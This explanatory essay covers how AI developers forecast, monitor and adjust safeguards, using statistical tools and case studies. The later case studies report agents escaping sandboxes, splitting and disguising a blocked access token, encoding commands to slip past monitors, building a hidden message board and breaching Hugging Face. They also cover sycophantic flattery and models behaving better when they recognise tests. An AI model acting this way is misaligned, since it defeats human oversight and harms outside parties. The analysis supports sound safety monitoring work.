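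Tools are harder to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to predict. For coding agents, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses and tested the simulation on about 120,000 sessions from its own staff. At first, an AI judge asked to identify the real continuation picked the simulated one instead 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

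The modest prefix error is reassuring for releases like these, which were successive versions of the same chatbot. Williams and colleagues caution that it doesn't show the method would still work after a sudden, large jump in what a model can do. They also found that a typical category varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one deployment to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. A developer should probably use its most recent traffic.

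### What a single reply leaves out

The simulation stops after one reply, so no user responds to the candidate. This matters most when the new version contains a stricter safeguard. Suppose users make 100 harmful requests and the candidate refuses 90 of them. The simulation predicts ten harmful replies. If 60 of the refused users rephrase their request and the candidate answers a quarter of the rephrased requests, there will be 15 more harmful replies. These numbers are invented, but many users in Kireyev's logs did try again after a refusal.

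The prefixes also contain the old model's replies. A candidate might have ended a dangerous conversation at the first message, but in the replay it may enter at the fifth, after the old model has helped. Traffic from before the release also doesn't show people learning over several weeks which wordings work on the new model, or telling others.

Williams and colleagues say that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. They give no numbers and don't describe the experiments, so it is unclear whether later turns matter little or the simulated users were unrealistic. OpenAI still lists multi-turn simulation as a possible improvement.

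The prefix error is somewhat better evidence. The researchers sampled GPT-5.4's traffic in March 2026, when users had already begun to react to the model. Replaying those prefixes instead of GPT-5.2's changed the rates by a factor of 2.5 at most, so early adaptation was probably modest in these categories. The comparison cannot detect slower adaptation, and it may be weak evidence about people determined to get past a safeguard.

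OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure harmful behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky prefixes more heavily and then correcting for it, a form of importance weighting. This would find rare failures with fewer samples, but it would still miss any that occur only on kinds of input the old model never received.

### Forecasts from public data

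Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, so the study also tested forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. Its users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The researchers regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each candidate model. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time.

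*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a safeguard has halved a harm. In the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. The importance-weighting formula predicts roughly this pattern, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats and barely contains inputs of this kind.

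Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often an OpenAI model judged their replies to WildChat prompts to be misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). Petri looks for severe misbehaviour such as deception, so the agreement could mean that ordinary chats reveal a tendency toward it. Sheahan and Carroll think it could also mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, but do not know which explanation is right.

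### Can models tell a test from real use?

Replaying real conversations should make a test harder to recognise. To check this with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked the model whether a conversation was a test, searched its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched for any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade it.

| | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
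|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The simulated conversations look much like real ones by all three measures. Nearly all of the 26.8% comes from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, so the figure is less general than it seems. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never said it was in an alignment test. When asked directly, it still identified almost every conversation from those eight as a test, so a model's failure to mention a test doesn't show that it can't identify one.

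Models may often recognise tests only by their format. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to obvious cues such as exam-style questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied the format and context of prompts separately and measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt gets a higher "test" score than a random ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best open model reached only 0.622 in this design, and several models that had looked like good detectors fell to about chance. Developers could therefore make some tests less recognisable by changing their format, though newer proprietary models may notice subtler cues.

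In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a simple linear measure of internal activity to separate test prompts from real conversations in six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal measure barely predicted which outputs did (the correlation was below 0.19). If the internal measure really captures this awareness, a monitor that counts statements such as "this looks like a test" could miss most of it.

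### Does awareness inflate safety scores?

The usual way to find out is to suppress a model's internal representations of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card as reporting "moderate increases in misaligned behavior" when the company suppressed one such representation. The model also mentioned tests less often. Suppressing random representations had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model does not explain the result.

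More specific damage to a model might make it mention tests less often. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified neurons whose activity changes when a model's reasoning mentions a test. They then held 5,000 of them at their ordinary average level. Across several models and benchmarks, the share of attempts that mentioned a test had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, and it fell to at most 1.4%.

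In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, which would be expected if awareness of being tested had made the model more careful. But the loss of statements about being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall. The same neurons also contribute directly to refusal, and when the researchers left that contribution in place, about half of the lost refusals returned, although the model still rarely mentioned tests. Experiments that suppress awareness may therefore overstate its effect on safety, because they can also weaken refusal directly. The rest of the fall could still come from awareness that the model doesn't express.

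Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model more cautious. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) compared cases where Qwen3-32B thought the user was testing its abilities with cases where it thought the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about ability. They then inserted such thoughts into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of the 11 inserted texts shifted compliance in the expected direction. A model that mistakes a safety test for a skills test could therefore look more dangerous than it is.

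A model's awareness of being tested is a particular problem for repeated adjustment because training can change it. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues compared successive training stages of the open model OLMo 3 and found that it mentioned tests much more often after reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues found that the share of outputs mentioning tests rose from 3.8% to 6.1% at the corresponding stage of the larger OLMo model, and rose less in the smaller model.

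Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it does not. If further training raises the share of test prompts it recognises from 20% to 60%, its refusal rate on the test will rise from 83% to 89%. Its refusal rate in real use will still be 80%, provided it doesn't mistake real requests for tests. The model would look safer to the developer only because it had become better at recognising the test.

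Evaluation awareness weakened Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, found signs of it in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade site Forkast. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

Astra received fewer serious flags than its predecessor in the simulation of internal coding tasks, which was a later use of Deployment Simulation. The simulation started from real work, so Astra was probably less able to tell it was being tested than in Apollo's tests. But Astra's less revealing reasoning may have lowered recall, and a realistic replay does not correct for that.

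## Deciding when to change course

The developer can compare the forecast with the first weeks of real data. The two will rarely match exactly, so the developer has to decide how large or lasting a gap would justify changing the safeguard again.

### Two errors and a delay

The developer can mistake noise for a problem and change a safeguard that still works, or it can miss that a safeguard is failing and leave it in place. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two errors for monitors that can stop a model mid-answer, and warns that missed detections give a false sense of security.

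Waiting for more data makes both errors less likely, but harm continues in the meantime. The illustrative monitor raises about 2,100 flags a week, with a standard deviation of 46. Suppose the count rises permanently by 92. At 80% recall, this means about 115 more harmful conversations a week.

| Alarm when the weekly count exceeds | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
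|---|---|---|
| 2,192 (two standard deviations above normal) | 44 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2,238 (three standard deviations above normal) | 741 weeks | 6.3 weeks |

The higher limit almost eliminates false alarms but lets through about 500 more harmful conversations before the developer reacts. The better limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If leaving a failing safeguard in place does nine times as much damage as changing it needlessly, the developer should act once the chance of a real deterioration exceeds 10%.

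### Control charts

Both rules in the table are simple control charts, a tool that factories have long used to watch production. In the general form that Feng and colleagues describe, a chart statistic summarises the data so far, and the monitor raises an alarm when the statistic first exceeds a control limit.

The statistic in the table is the latest weekly count. Because it leaves out earlier weeks, the chart is poor at detecting small, lasting changes. If the weekly count rose by only 46 flags, detecting the change with the three-standard-deviation rule would take 44 weeks on average.

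A cumulative-sum chart adds up the evidence instead. If z(t) is the number of standard deviations by which week t's count is above normal, the statistic is

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

An ordinary week lowers the total by 0.5 on average, and a week one standard deviation above the mean raises it by 0.5. With a control limit of about 4.8, false alarms are about as rare as under the three-standard-deviation rule, but the chart detects the 46-flag rise in about ten weeks.

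Either chart requires the developer to know the normal level, which a new safeguard changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible causes of a shift, including new kinds of prompts, changed tools and new refusal policies. Any bias in the count also affects the alarm, so the causal criteria from the hospital study matter here too.

### Twenty useless safeguards

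A developer that keeps trying safeguards will eventually find one that appears to work. If it tries 20 that do nothing and tests each once at the 5% level, in independent trials, the chance that at least one appears to work is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false success by the number of tests. Testing each safeguard at the 0.25% level keeps the overall chance below 5%. But each trial then needs roughly twice as many conversations to keep an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that works.

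When a developer looks repeatedly at one growing dataset, each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree with each other. With 20 equally spaced looks at a single useless safeguard, the chance of at least one significant result is about 25%, compared with 64% for 20 independent tests. However, this chance keeps growing with each further look. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a trap, because an ordinary test repeated on an endless stream of data will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is stable.

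One way to control false alarms is to fix the review dates in advance. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) applies the Bonferroni correction across a fixed schedule of reviews and proves that, with enough data at each review, the chance of any false alarm stays within the chosen limit. The guarantee would not cover an extra review prompted by a worrying news story.

### Betting against a hypothesis

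Other methods, such as confidence sequences, let the developer check the results after every conversation and stop at any time. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single planned look. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

An e-process does the same for a test. It works like the balance of a gambler who starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable to the gambler if the hypothesis were true. If the balance grows large, the hypothesis is probably false.

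Suppose a developer wants to know whether more than 10% of the conversations in a high-risk category are harmful, and suspects that the rate has risen to 30%. Reviewers read conversations one at a time. Each harmful conversation multiplies the gambler's money by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each harmless one by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain.

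| Conversation | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0 |
| 1 | Harmful | 3.0 |
| 2 | Harmless | 2.3 |
| 3 | Harmless | 1.8 |
| 4 | Harmful | 5.4 |
| 5 | Harmful | 16.3 |
| 6 | Harmless | 12.7 |
| 7 | Harmful | 38.1 |

At the 5% level, the alarm goes off when the money reaches 1/0.05, or 20, which happens here at the seventh conversation. This threshold comes from Ville's inequality. If more than 5% of gamblers in a fair game reached 20 and stopped, their money alone would raise the average above the one unit each started with. The chance of ever reaching 20 in a fair game is therefore at most 5%, however many conversations the reviewers read. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor by the same standard, limiting the probability that it ever raises a false alarm.

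*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) calls the money a test martingale if every bet is exactly fair under the hypothesis. An e-process is any non-negative running total that never exceeds a test martingale.

The choice of bet affects how soon the gambler raises an alarm. If the true rate is 30%, this takes a little over 20 conversations on average. If it is 15%, the hypothesis is still false, but this gambler loses money in the long run and will probably never raise an alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) makes the same point about the choice of metric, since a monitor may have almost no power to detect a shift in a direction its metric doesn't capture. The developer can split the money between several bets, or change the bet as it learns, as long as it places each bet before seeing the result.

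A long good period also delays the alarm. After 50 conversations at a 10% rate, the gambler typically has about 0.003 units left. If the rate then jumps to 30%, reaching 20 units takes about 57 more conversations. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay because its total can't fall below zero, but it gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. A developer can keep that limit by setting aside part of the money to start new bets at regular intervals.

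*Who Drifted* (2026) compared these approaches for detecting when an AI judge becomes harsher or more lenient. A rolling test with no correction for repeated looks raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A method related to the cumulative-sum chart kept false alarms within its limit, but it detected a subtle shift toward leniency only 8% and 40% of the time on the two datasets. The e-process detected all the shifts and kept false alarms within its limit. A lenient judge has lower recall, so this kind of check could keep a developer from mistaking safeguard B for safeguard A.

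### Alarms for deployed models

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from an AI. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

AI-labelled rate on the large sample + (human-labelled rate − AI-labelled rate on the small sample)

Suppose the AI finds failures in 4% of a large sample, and in a smaller sample it finds 3% where humans find 6%. The estimate adds the 3-point difference to the 4%, giving 7%. The method raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average failure rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a tolerance. It extends a method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which used only true labels and was designed to ignore harmless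 shifts.

The limit on false alarms holds even if the AI's labels are poor, because the human labels correct them. If a new safeguard made the AI miss more failures, the correction would grow, as long as the humans labelled a random sample correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 AI labels per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with step 530 using human labels alone. Using GPT-4.1 to produce the AI labels moved the alarm up to about step 450. Most of the delay remained, even though the experiments generally allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm.

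Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment. If harm doubles after 50 normal weeks, the average is only 9% higher five weeks later. A developer should probably restart the average with each new version of its safeguard. Rare harms are a bigger obstacle. There were 220 human labels from the 220 steps between the breach and the alarm. At the illustrative harm rate of 0.2%, 220 random conversations would probably include no harmful ones.

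Other methods raise an alarm within a single conversation or task. In the e-valuator method of Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier model scores each step of an AI agent's work. The method estimates how much more likely the series of scores is in failed tasks than in successful ones, and uses that ratio as evidence that the task will fail. Because the ratio is only an estimate, the method sets its alarm limit using past successful tasks instead of relying on Ville's inequality.

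On one question-answering dataset, e-valuator caught 78% of failures and wrongly stopped 31% of successful tasks when false alarms were limited to 40%. Stopping tasks when the raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failures but wrongly stopped 60% of successful tasks.

Schirmer and colleagues found that a simple threshold on the verifier's score can be competitive if the developer calibrates it on labelled data. On mathematical problems, e-valuator caught more wrong answers, but the threshold detected the ones it caught earlier, about halfway through the answer. This comparison may favour the threshold, because it measures delay only for the errors each method caught, and the extra errors e-valuator caught may have taken longer to detect. One version of e-valuator also exceeded its false-alarm limit for one of the two models.

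The verifier's quality mattered more than the method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a trained verifier with the model's own token probabilities, the share of errors caught at a false-alarm rate near 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

The false-alarm limits in these studies would be far too loose for a large service. In the illustration, even a 5% rate would stop about 50,000 harmless conversations a week to catch at most 2,000 harmful ones. A 0.05% limit is possible in principle, but calibrating it would take at least 22,000 successful examples by Sadhuka and colleagues' formula.

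The developer also has to repeat the calibration when it changes the model. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced one model with a smaller one and set a target miss rate of 10%. The miss rate was 8.9% with fresh calibration data and 15.4% with calibration on the old model's scores.

### When no harm has occurred yet

For the most severe harms, the developer hopes to see no events at all, which leaves nothing to chart. It can still calculate how high the rate could be. If harm occurs with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

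p ≈ 3/n

To show that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 300,000 conversations without the harm. If the monitor has 80% recall, the developer needs 375,000 conversations without a flag, because the monitor would miss a fifth of any events. At 40% recall, the developer needs 750,000. If one event does occur, the requirement at full recall rises from 300,000 to about 474,000.

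A popular chatbot can reach these numbers in days, but other industries often can't. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that proving very low accident rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points to a similar warning, in the international safety standard IEC 61508, about testing for ultra-high reliability. For AI services, knowing the recall is usually harder than reaching these numbers.

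### Does the old record still count?

The 3/n rule assumes that p stays the same. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain that standard methods therefore treat any change to a system, or to how people use it, as invalidating the earlier trials. A developer that changes its safeguard every week would have to restart the count each time.

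That seems too strict when the change is an improvement. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe that engineers have long used the failure records of old mechanical systems to assess new ones, but that this is harder with software because an intended improvement can introduce new failures.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show how far an old version's record can support confidence in a new one. They consider an assessor who believes, with probability φ, that the new version is no less safe than the old one, however safe the old one turns out to be. Even an unlimited failure-free record for the old version then guarantees a confidence of only φ in the new one. If φ is 90%, the new version needs some record of its own to reach 95%. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, their formula gives about 83,000 failure-free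 trials, provided the assessor also gave each version some prior chance of failing less than once in a million trials. This is far fewer than 300,000, but it depends on the 90% being justified.

The assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one has to hold however safe the old one turns out to be. If the assessor believes only that new versions are usually no worse than old ones, a long perfect record for the old version can eventually lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one, because a safer old version is harder to match.

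The strong assumption is most plausible when a developer adds an independent filter and changes nothing else. The new system then fails only where the old one also failed, at least until users change their behaviour in response. The assumption is less plausible for further training, which can make the model fail on requests it used to handle safely.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's March 2026 report *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* is a good test of this reasoning. The company monitored tens of millions of trajectories, records of what an agent did during a task. None triggered a highest-severity alert, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert. At the time of the report, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

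With a cautious count of ten million trajectories, the 3/n rule puts the rate of highest-severity alerts below 3 in ten million. The bound on the rate of actual severe misbehaviour, however, depends on the monitor's recall, which is unknown.

| Assumed recall | Upper bound on the true rate | Severe cases this allows in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.75 in ten million | About 4 |
| 10% | 3 in a million | 30 |
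| 1% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 0% | None | Any number |

So even if the monitor catches only one in 100 cases of some kind of severe misbehaviour, the record shows that this kind was probably still rare. But the record is no evidence against misbehaviour that the monitor can't detect at all. Such misbehaviour is hard to rule out, because some of the agents that OpenAI caught had encoded their commands in a way that could get past a monitor.

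The monitor reportedly flagged everything that employees had reported independently, which is some evidence of high recall. If employees had reported 30 incidents, catching all of them would suggest recall of at least 90% on incidents of that kind. But employees only report what they notice, and they and the monitor might both miss a well-hidden sabotage attempt.

The 1,000 moderate alerts amount to at most about one in 10,000 trajectories, which is again a monitored rate and not the true one.

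OpenAI's monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest, up to about 10,000 trajectories for every ten million, came mainly from custom or local setups, where agents may behave differently. The agents and the monitor may also have changed during the period, in which case the 3/n rule describes an average over several systems. The rule doesn't bound the risk from the more capable agents that OpenAI deployed and monitored later.

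### Rules fixed in advance

All these guarantees assume that the developer chose its test before seeing the results. A written plan makes that easier to check. Medical regulation offers a precedent. In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI-based medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to the device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission as long as it follows the plan.

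The FDA's guidance recommends three parts. The last column shows what each might contain for the illustrative filter.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Equivalent for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Strictness may vary between 4 and 8, by one step at a time |
| Modification protocol | How it will gather data, retrain, test and release each change, and the criteria each must meet | A weekly weighted audit, a holdback trial and a fixed alarm limit |
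| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and how it will reduce the risks | Expected harm and wrongful refusals at each setting |

A change that fails its test does not go ahead, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new review. Further training of the filter's underlying model would fall outside the plan, because it could change the monitor's recall, among other things.

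The plan should also set how much evidence each action requires. If the developer expects ten changes a year and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly approving any of them, it can allow 0.5% for each, so an e-process against the hypothesis that a change is unsafe must reach 200 before the developer approves the change. The threshold for going back to a stricter setting can be lower, perhaps 20, because a mistake would only cause some extra refusals for a few weeks. The plan should include the earlier rule that the developer audits recall before loosening the filter.

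Some events should trigger action without a sequential test. If a developer claims that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in ten million conversations, and one occurs in the first 100,000, the chance of seeing it that early was at most 1% if the claim is true. That justifies a pause while staff investigate. Staff also have to investigate after other alarms because, as Banerjee and Raju point out, current monitoring methods detect that risk has passed a limit but don't estimate where it comes from.

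Reverting a safeguard doesn't restore the earlier conditions. Users may have adapted in the meantime, so the developer should treat the old setting as a new deployment and measure it again.

The medical precedent is weaker for AI safeguards in two ways. First, attackers, unlike diseases, might read a change control plan and adapt to it, so a developer may need to keep its exact alarm limits confidential. Second, the FDA approves a plan before the manufacturer can use it, while an AI developer that writes its own plan can rewrite it after poor results. Giving a dated copy to an outside auditor would at least make such a revision visible, and would let the auditor see the confidential limits.

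## Conditions for reliable adaptation, tested on documented cases

A written plan can stop a developer from changing its tests after the fact, but it can't make poor data informative or undo a disaster. Repeated adjustment is reliable only if the developer learns something true about harm from each round and can still run another. Six conditions make that likely.

### The six conditions

1. The developer has a reserved measure of harm. Without one, it can't tell a fall in harm from a fall in recall.
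2. The safeguard's setting varies independently of the monitored rate. Otherwise the developer can't learn how much the safeguard does.
3. Corrections come more slowly than the feedback on them. Otherwise the developer may overshoot by more each time.
4. Conditions change only a little at each step. After a large change in the model, its users or its tools, evidence about the last version may not apply to the new one.
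5. The system can't alter its monitor. If it can, an absence of alerts may mean only that the system has switched them off.
6. People can survive and reverse the failures. Otherwise the first serious failure ends the process, and nobody gets to apply the lesson.

The sixth condition is necessary when a developer plans to learn about a failure by letting it happen. The first and fifth are necessary because the remaining conditions only help a developer use its data well, and can't correct data that measure the wrong thing or that the system has edited. The reserved measure can be crude if the developer needs only a rough idea of recall. Occasionally the developer can replace it with an argument, for example that a cap on the number of messages per hour is unlikely to change how well a monitor recognises a harmful message.

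A developer can relax any of the other three conditions by accepting other drawbacks, taking more time or meeting another of the three more fully. If it accepts the extra needless refusals from a filter that is stricter than necessary, it doesn't need to know the filter's effect as exactly and can vary the setting less. If its data arrive late, it can make smaller corrections instead of waiting longer.

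A developer can also make a larger change if fewer people are exposed to it. Suppose the developer of the illustrative service, which has 2,000 harmful conversations a week, wants to release a model that might raise the harm rate tenfold. A full release could lead to 20,000 harmful conversations in the first week. If only 5% of users got the model, there would be at most 1,000 among them, plus the usual 1,900 among everyone else. Limiting the release works only when harm grows with the number of users. A model that can break into other companies' computers may do so in a single test run.

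### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's handling of a model in 2026 followed the recommended sequence more closely than most published cases. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and gave it to a limited group of staff. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat app, but the task's public rules called for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and reassembled them when its program ran.

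OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

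The pause gave OpenAI time to study the failures before it made its next change, and the limited access kept the failures small. Not all of them could be reversed, though. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants in the public contest had already used its method in their own entries. Although this method was a harmless way to train small models faster, a dangerous one would have been just as hard to take back.

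The replay is weak evidence about anything beyond the replayed cases. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not repeat its misbehaviour, because its outputs are partly random and the reconstructed environments are imperfect. When a replay produces no incident, the safeguards may have worked or there may have been nothing to catch. Suppose a developer replays 20 cases, the model misbehaves again in 12, and the monitor catches all 12. At 95% confidence, the monitor's recall on failures of this kind could be as low as 78%. If the developer wrongly counted all 20 cases as successes, it would put the lower limit at 86%.

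The severity ratings also depend partly on luck. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran.

OpenAI changed the training, the monitor and the users' controls together, without a comparison group, so nobody can tell which change had the most effect. The company reports that improving the model's results on the incident-derived tests made it safer in real use. That suggests the tests reflect safety in real use, although OpenAI gives no figures. But once a developer trains a model to do better on such tests, it can no longer treat them as reserved for evaluation. OpenAI has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt users less, and a fresh check of recall matters most after that kind of change.

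### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, having overruled a warning from outside its main metrics. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release.

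OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't specifically mention sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for it. The company had to choose between the positive results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

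The A/B test provided the independent variation that the second condition requires, but it measured users' approval rather than harm. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model with much the same kind of signal it had just trained the model to increase. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

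The testers' impressions were closer to a reserved measure. They were also vague, and it is easy to give them too much credit in hindsight. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and one case can't show how often that happens. A developer could find out by recording testers' verdicts before each release and comparing them with how the update turned out. Until then, it could treat unease among several experts as a reason to delay and look for a specific problem.

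The correction went better than the decision to release. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this without knowing which part of the update was at fault, because the previous version had been in use only days earlier. Easy reversal can make up for poor knowledge of what each change does. But OpenAI couldn't reverse anything that users had already done on the model's advice.

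### Monitoring after the Hugging Face incident

The third case began with a correction that failed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages. Agents had been using it since May as a message board and a route to the internet. On July 4 their activity crashed it. The security team blocked one known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. By July 8 the agents had internet access again and had built another board.

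The security team had repaired the outage without understanding its cause. Another team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, more than five weeks earlier, but the leaders of the July response did not know how significant it was. The third condition therefore depends on how fast information moves through a company as well as how fast the monitor works.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors could have helped, but the company was not running them on these evaluations. The Tribune reports that they now cover every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the monitoring takes additional computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use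 to run. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule favours stopping when the evidence is unclear, which makes sense when staff can easily undo a pause but not an intrusion.

OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

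### Why a replay can't measure recall on new incidents

Recall is an average over all the harm that occurs, including kinds that nobody has seen yet, so a replay can show that a monitor would catch a known incident if it happened again, but not what share of new incidents the monitor would catch.

One reason is that the developer has usually used the incident to improve the monitor. While investigating the July attack, OpenAI used hindsight to raise its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. After that, the incident could no longer serve as a held-out test of any monitor that benefited from the work.

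Known incidents are an unrepresentative sample because they include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Suppose misbehaviour comes in ten equally common kinds. The developer has seen two and tuned its monitor to catch both every time, but the monitor catches only 30% of the other eight. Replaying the known incidents will show 100% recall, while the true figure is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 30%, or 44%. A long incident may contain thousands of suspicious actions, but these involve the same task and loopholes, so they provide much less information than thousands of separate incidents would.

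A replay also leaves out the people who have to respond. Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and the agents carried on, though the company may be right in believing its staff would have had time to interrupt the attack. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, adds that the company made the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

A developer can make replays more informative by tuning the monitor on all but one kind of incident, testing it on the kind left out, and repeating this for each kind. The results would still cover only known kinds of incident, but they would show how well the monitor generalises from some kinds to others.

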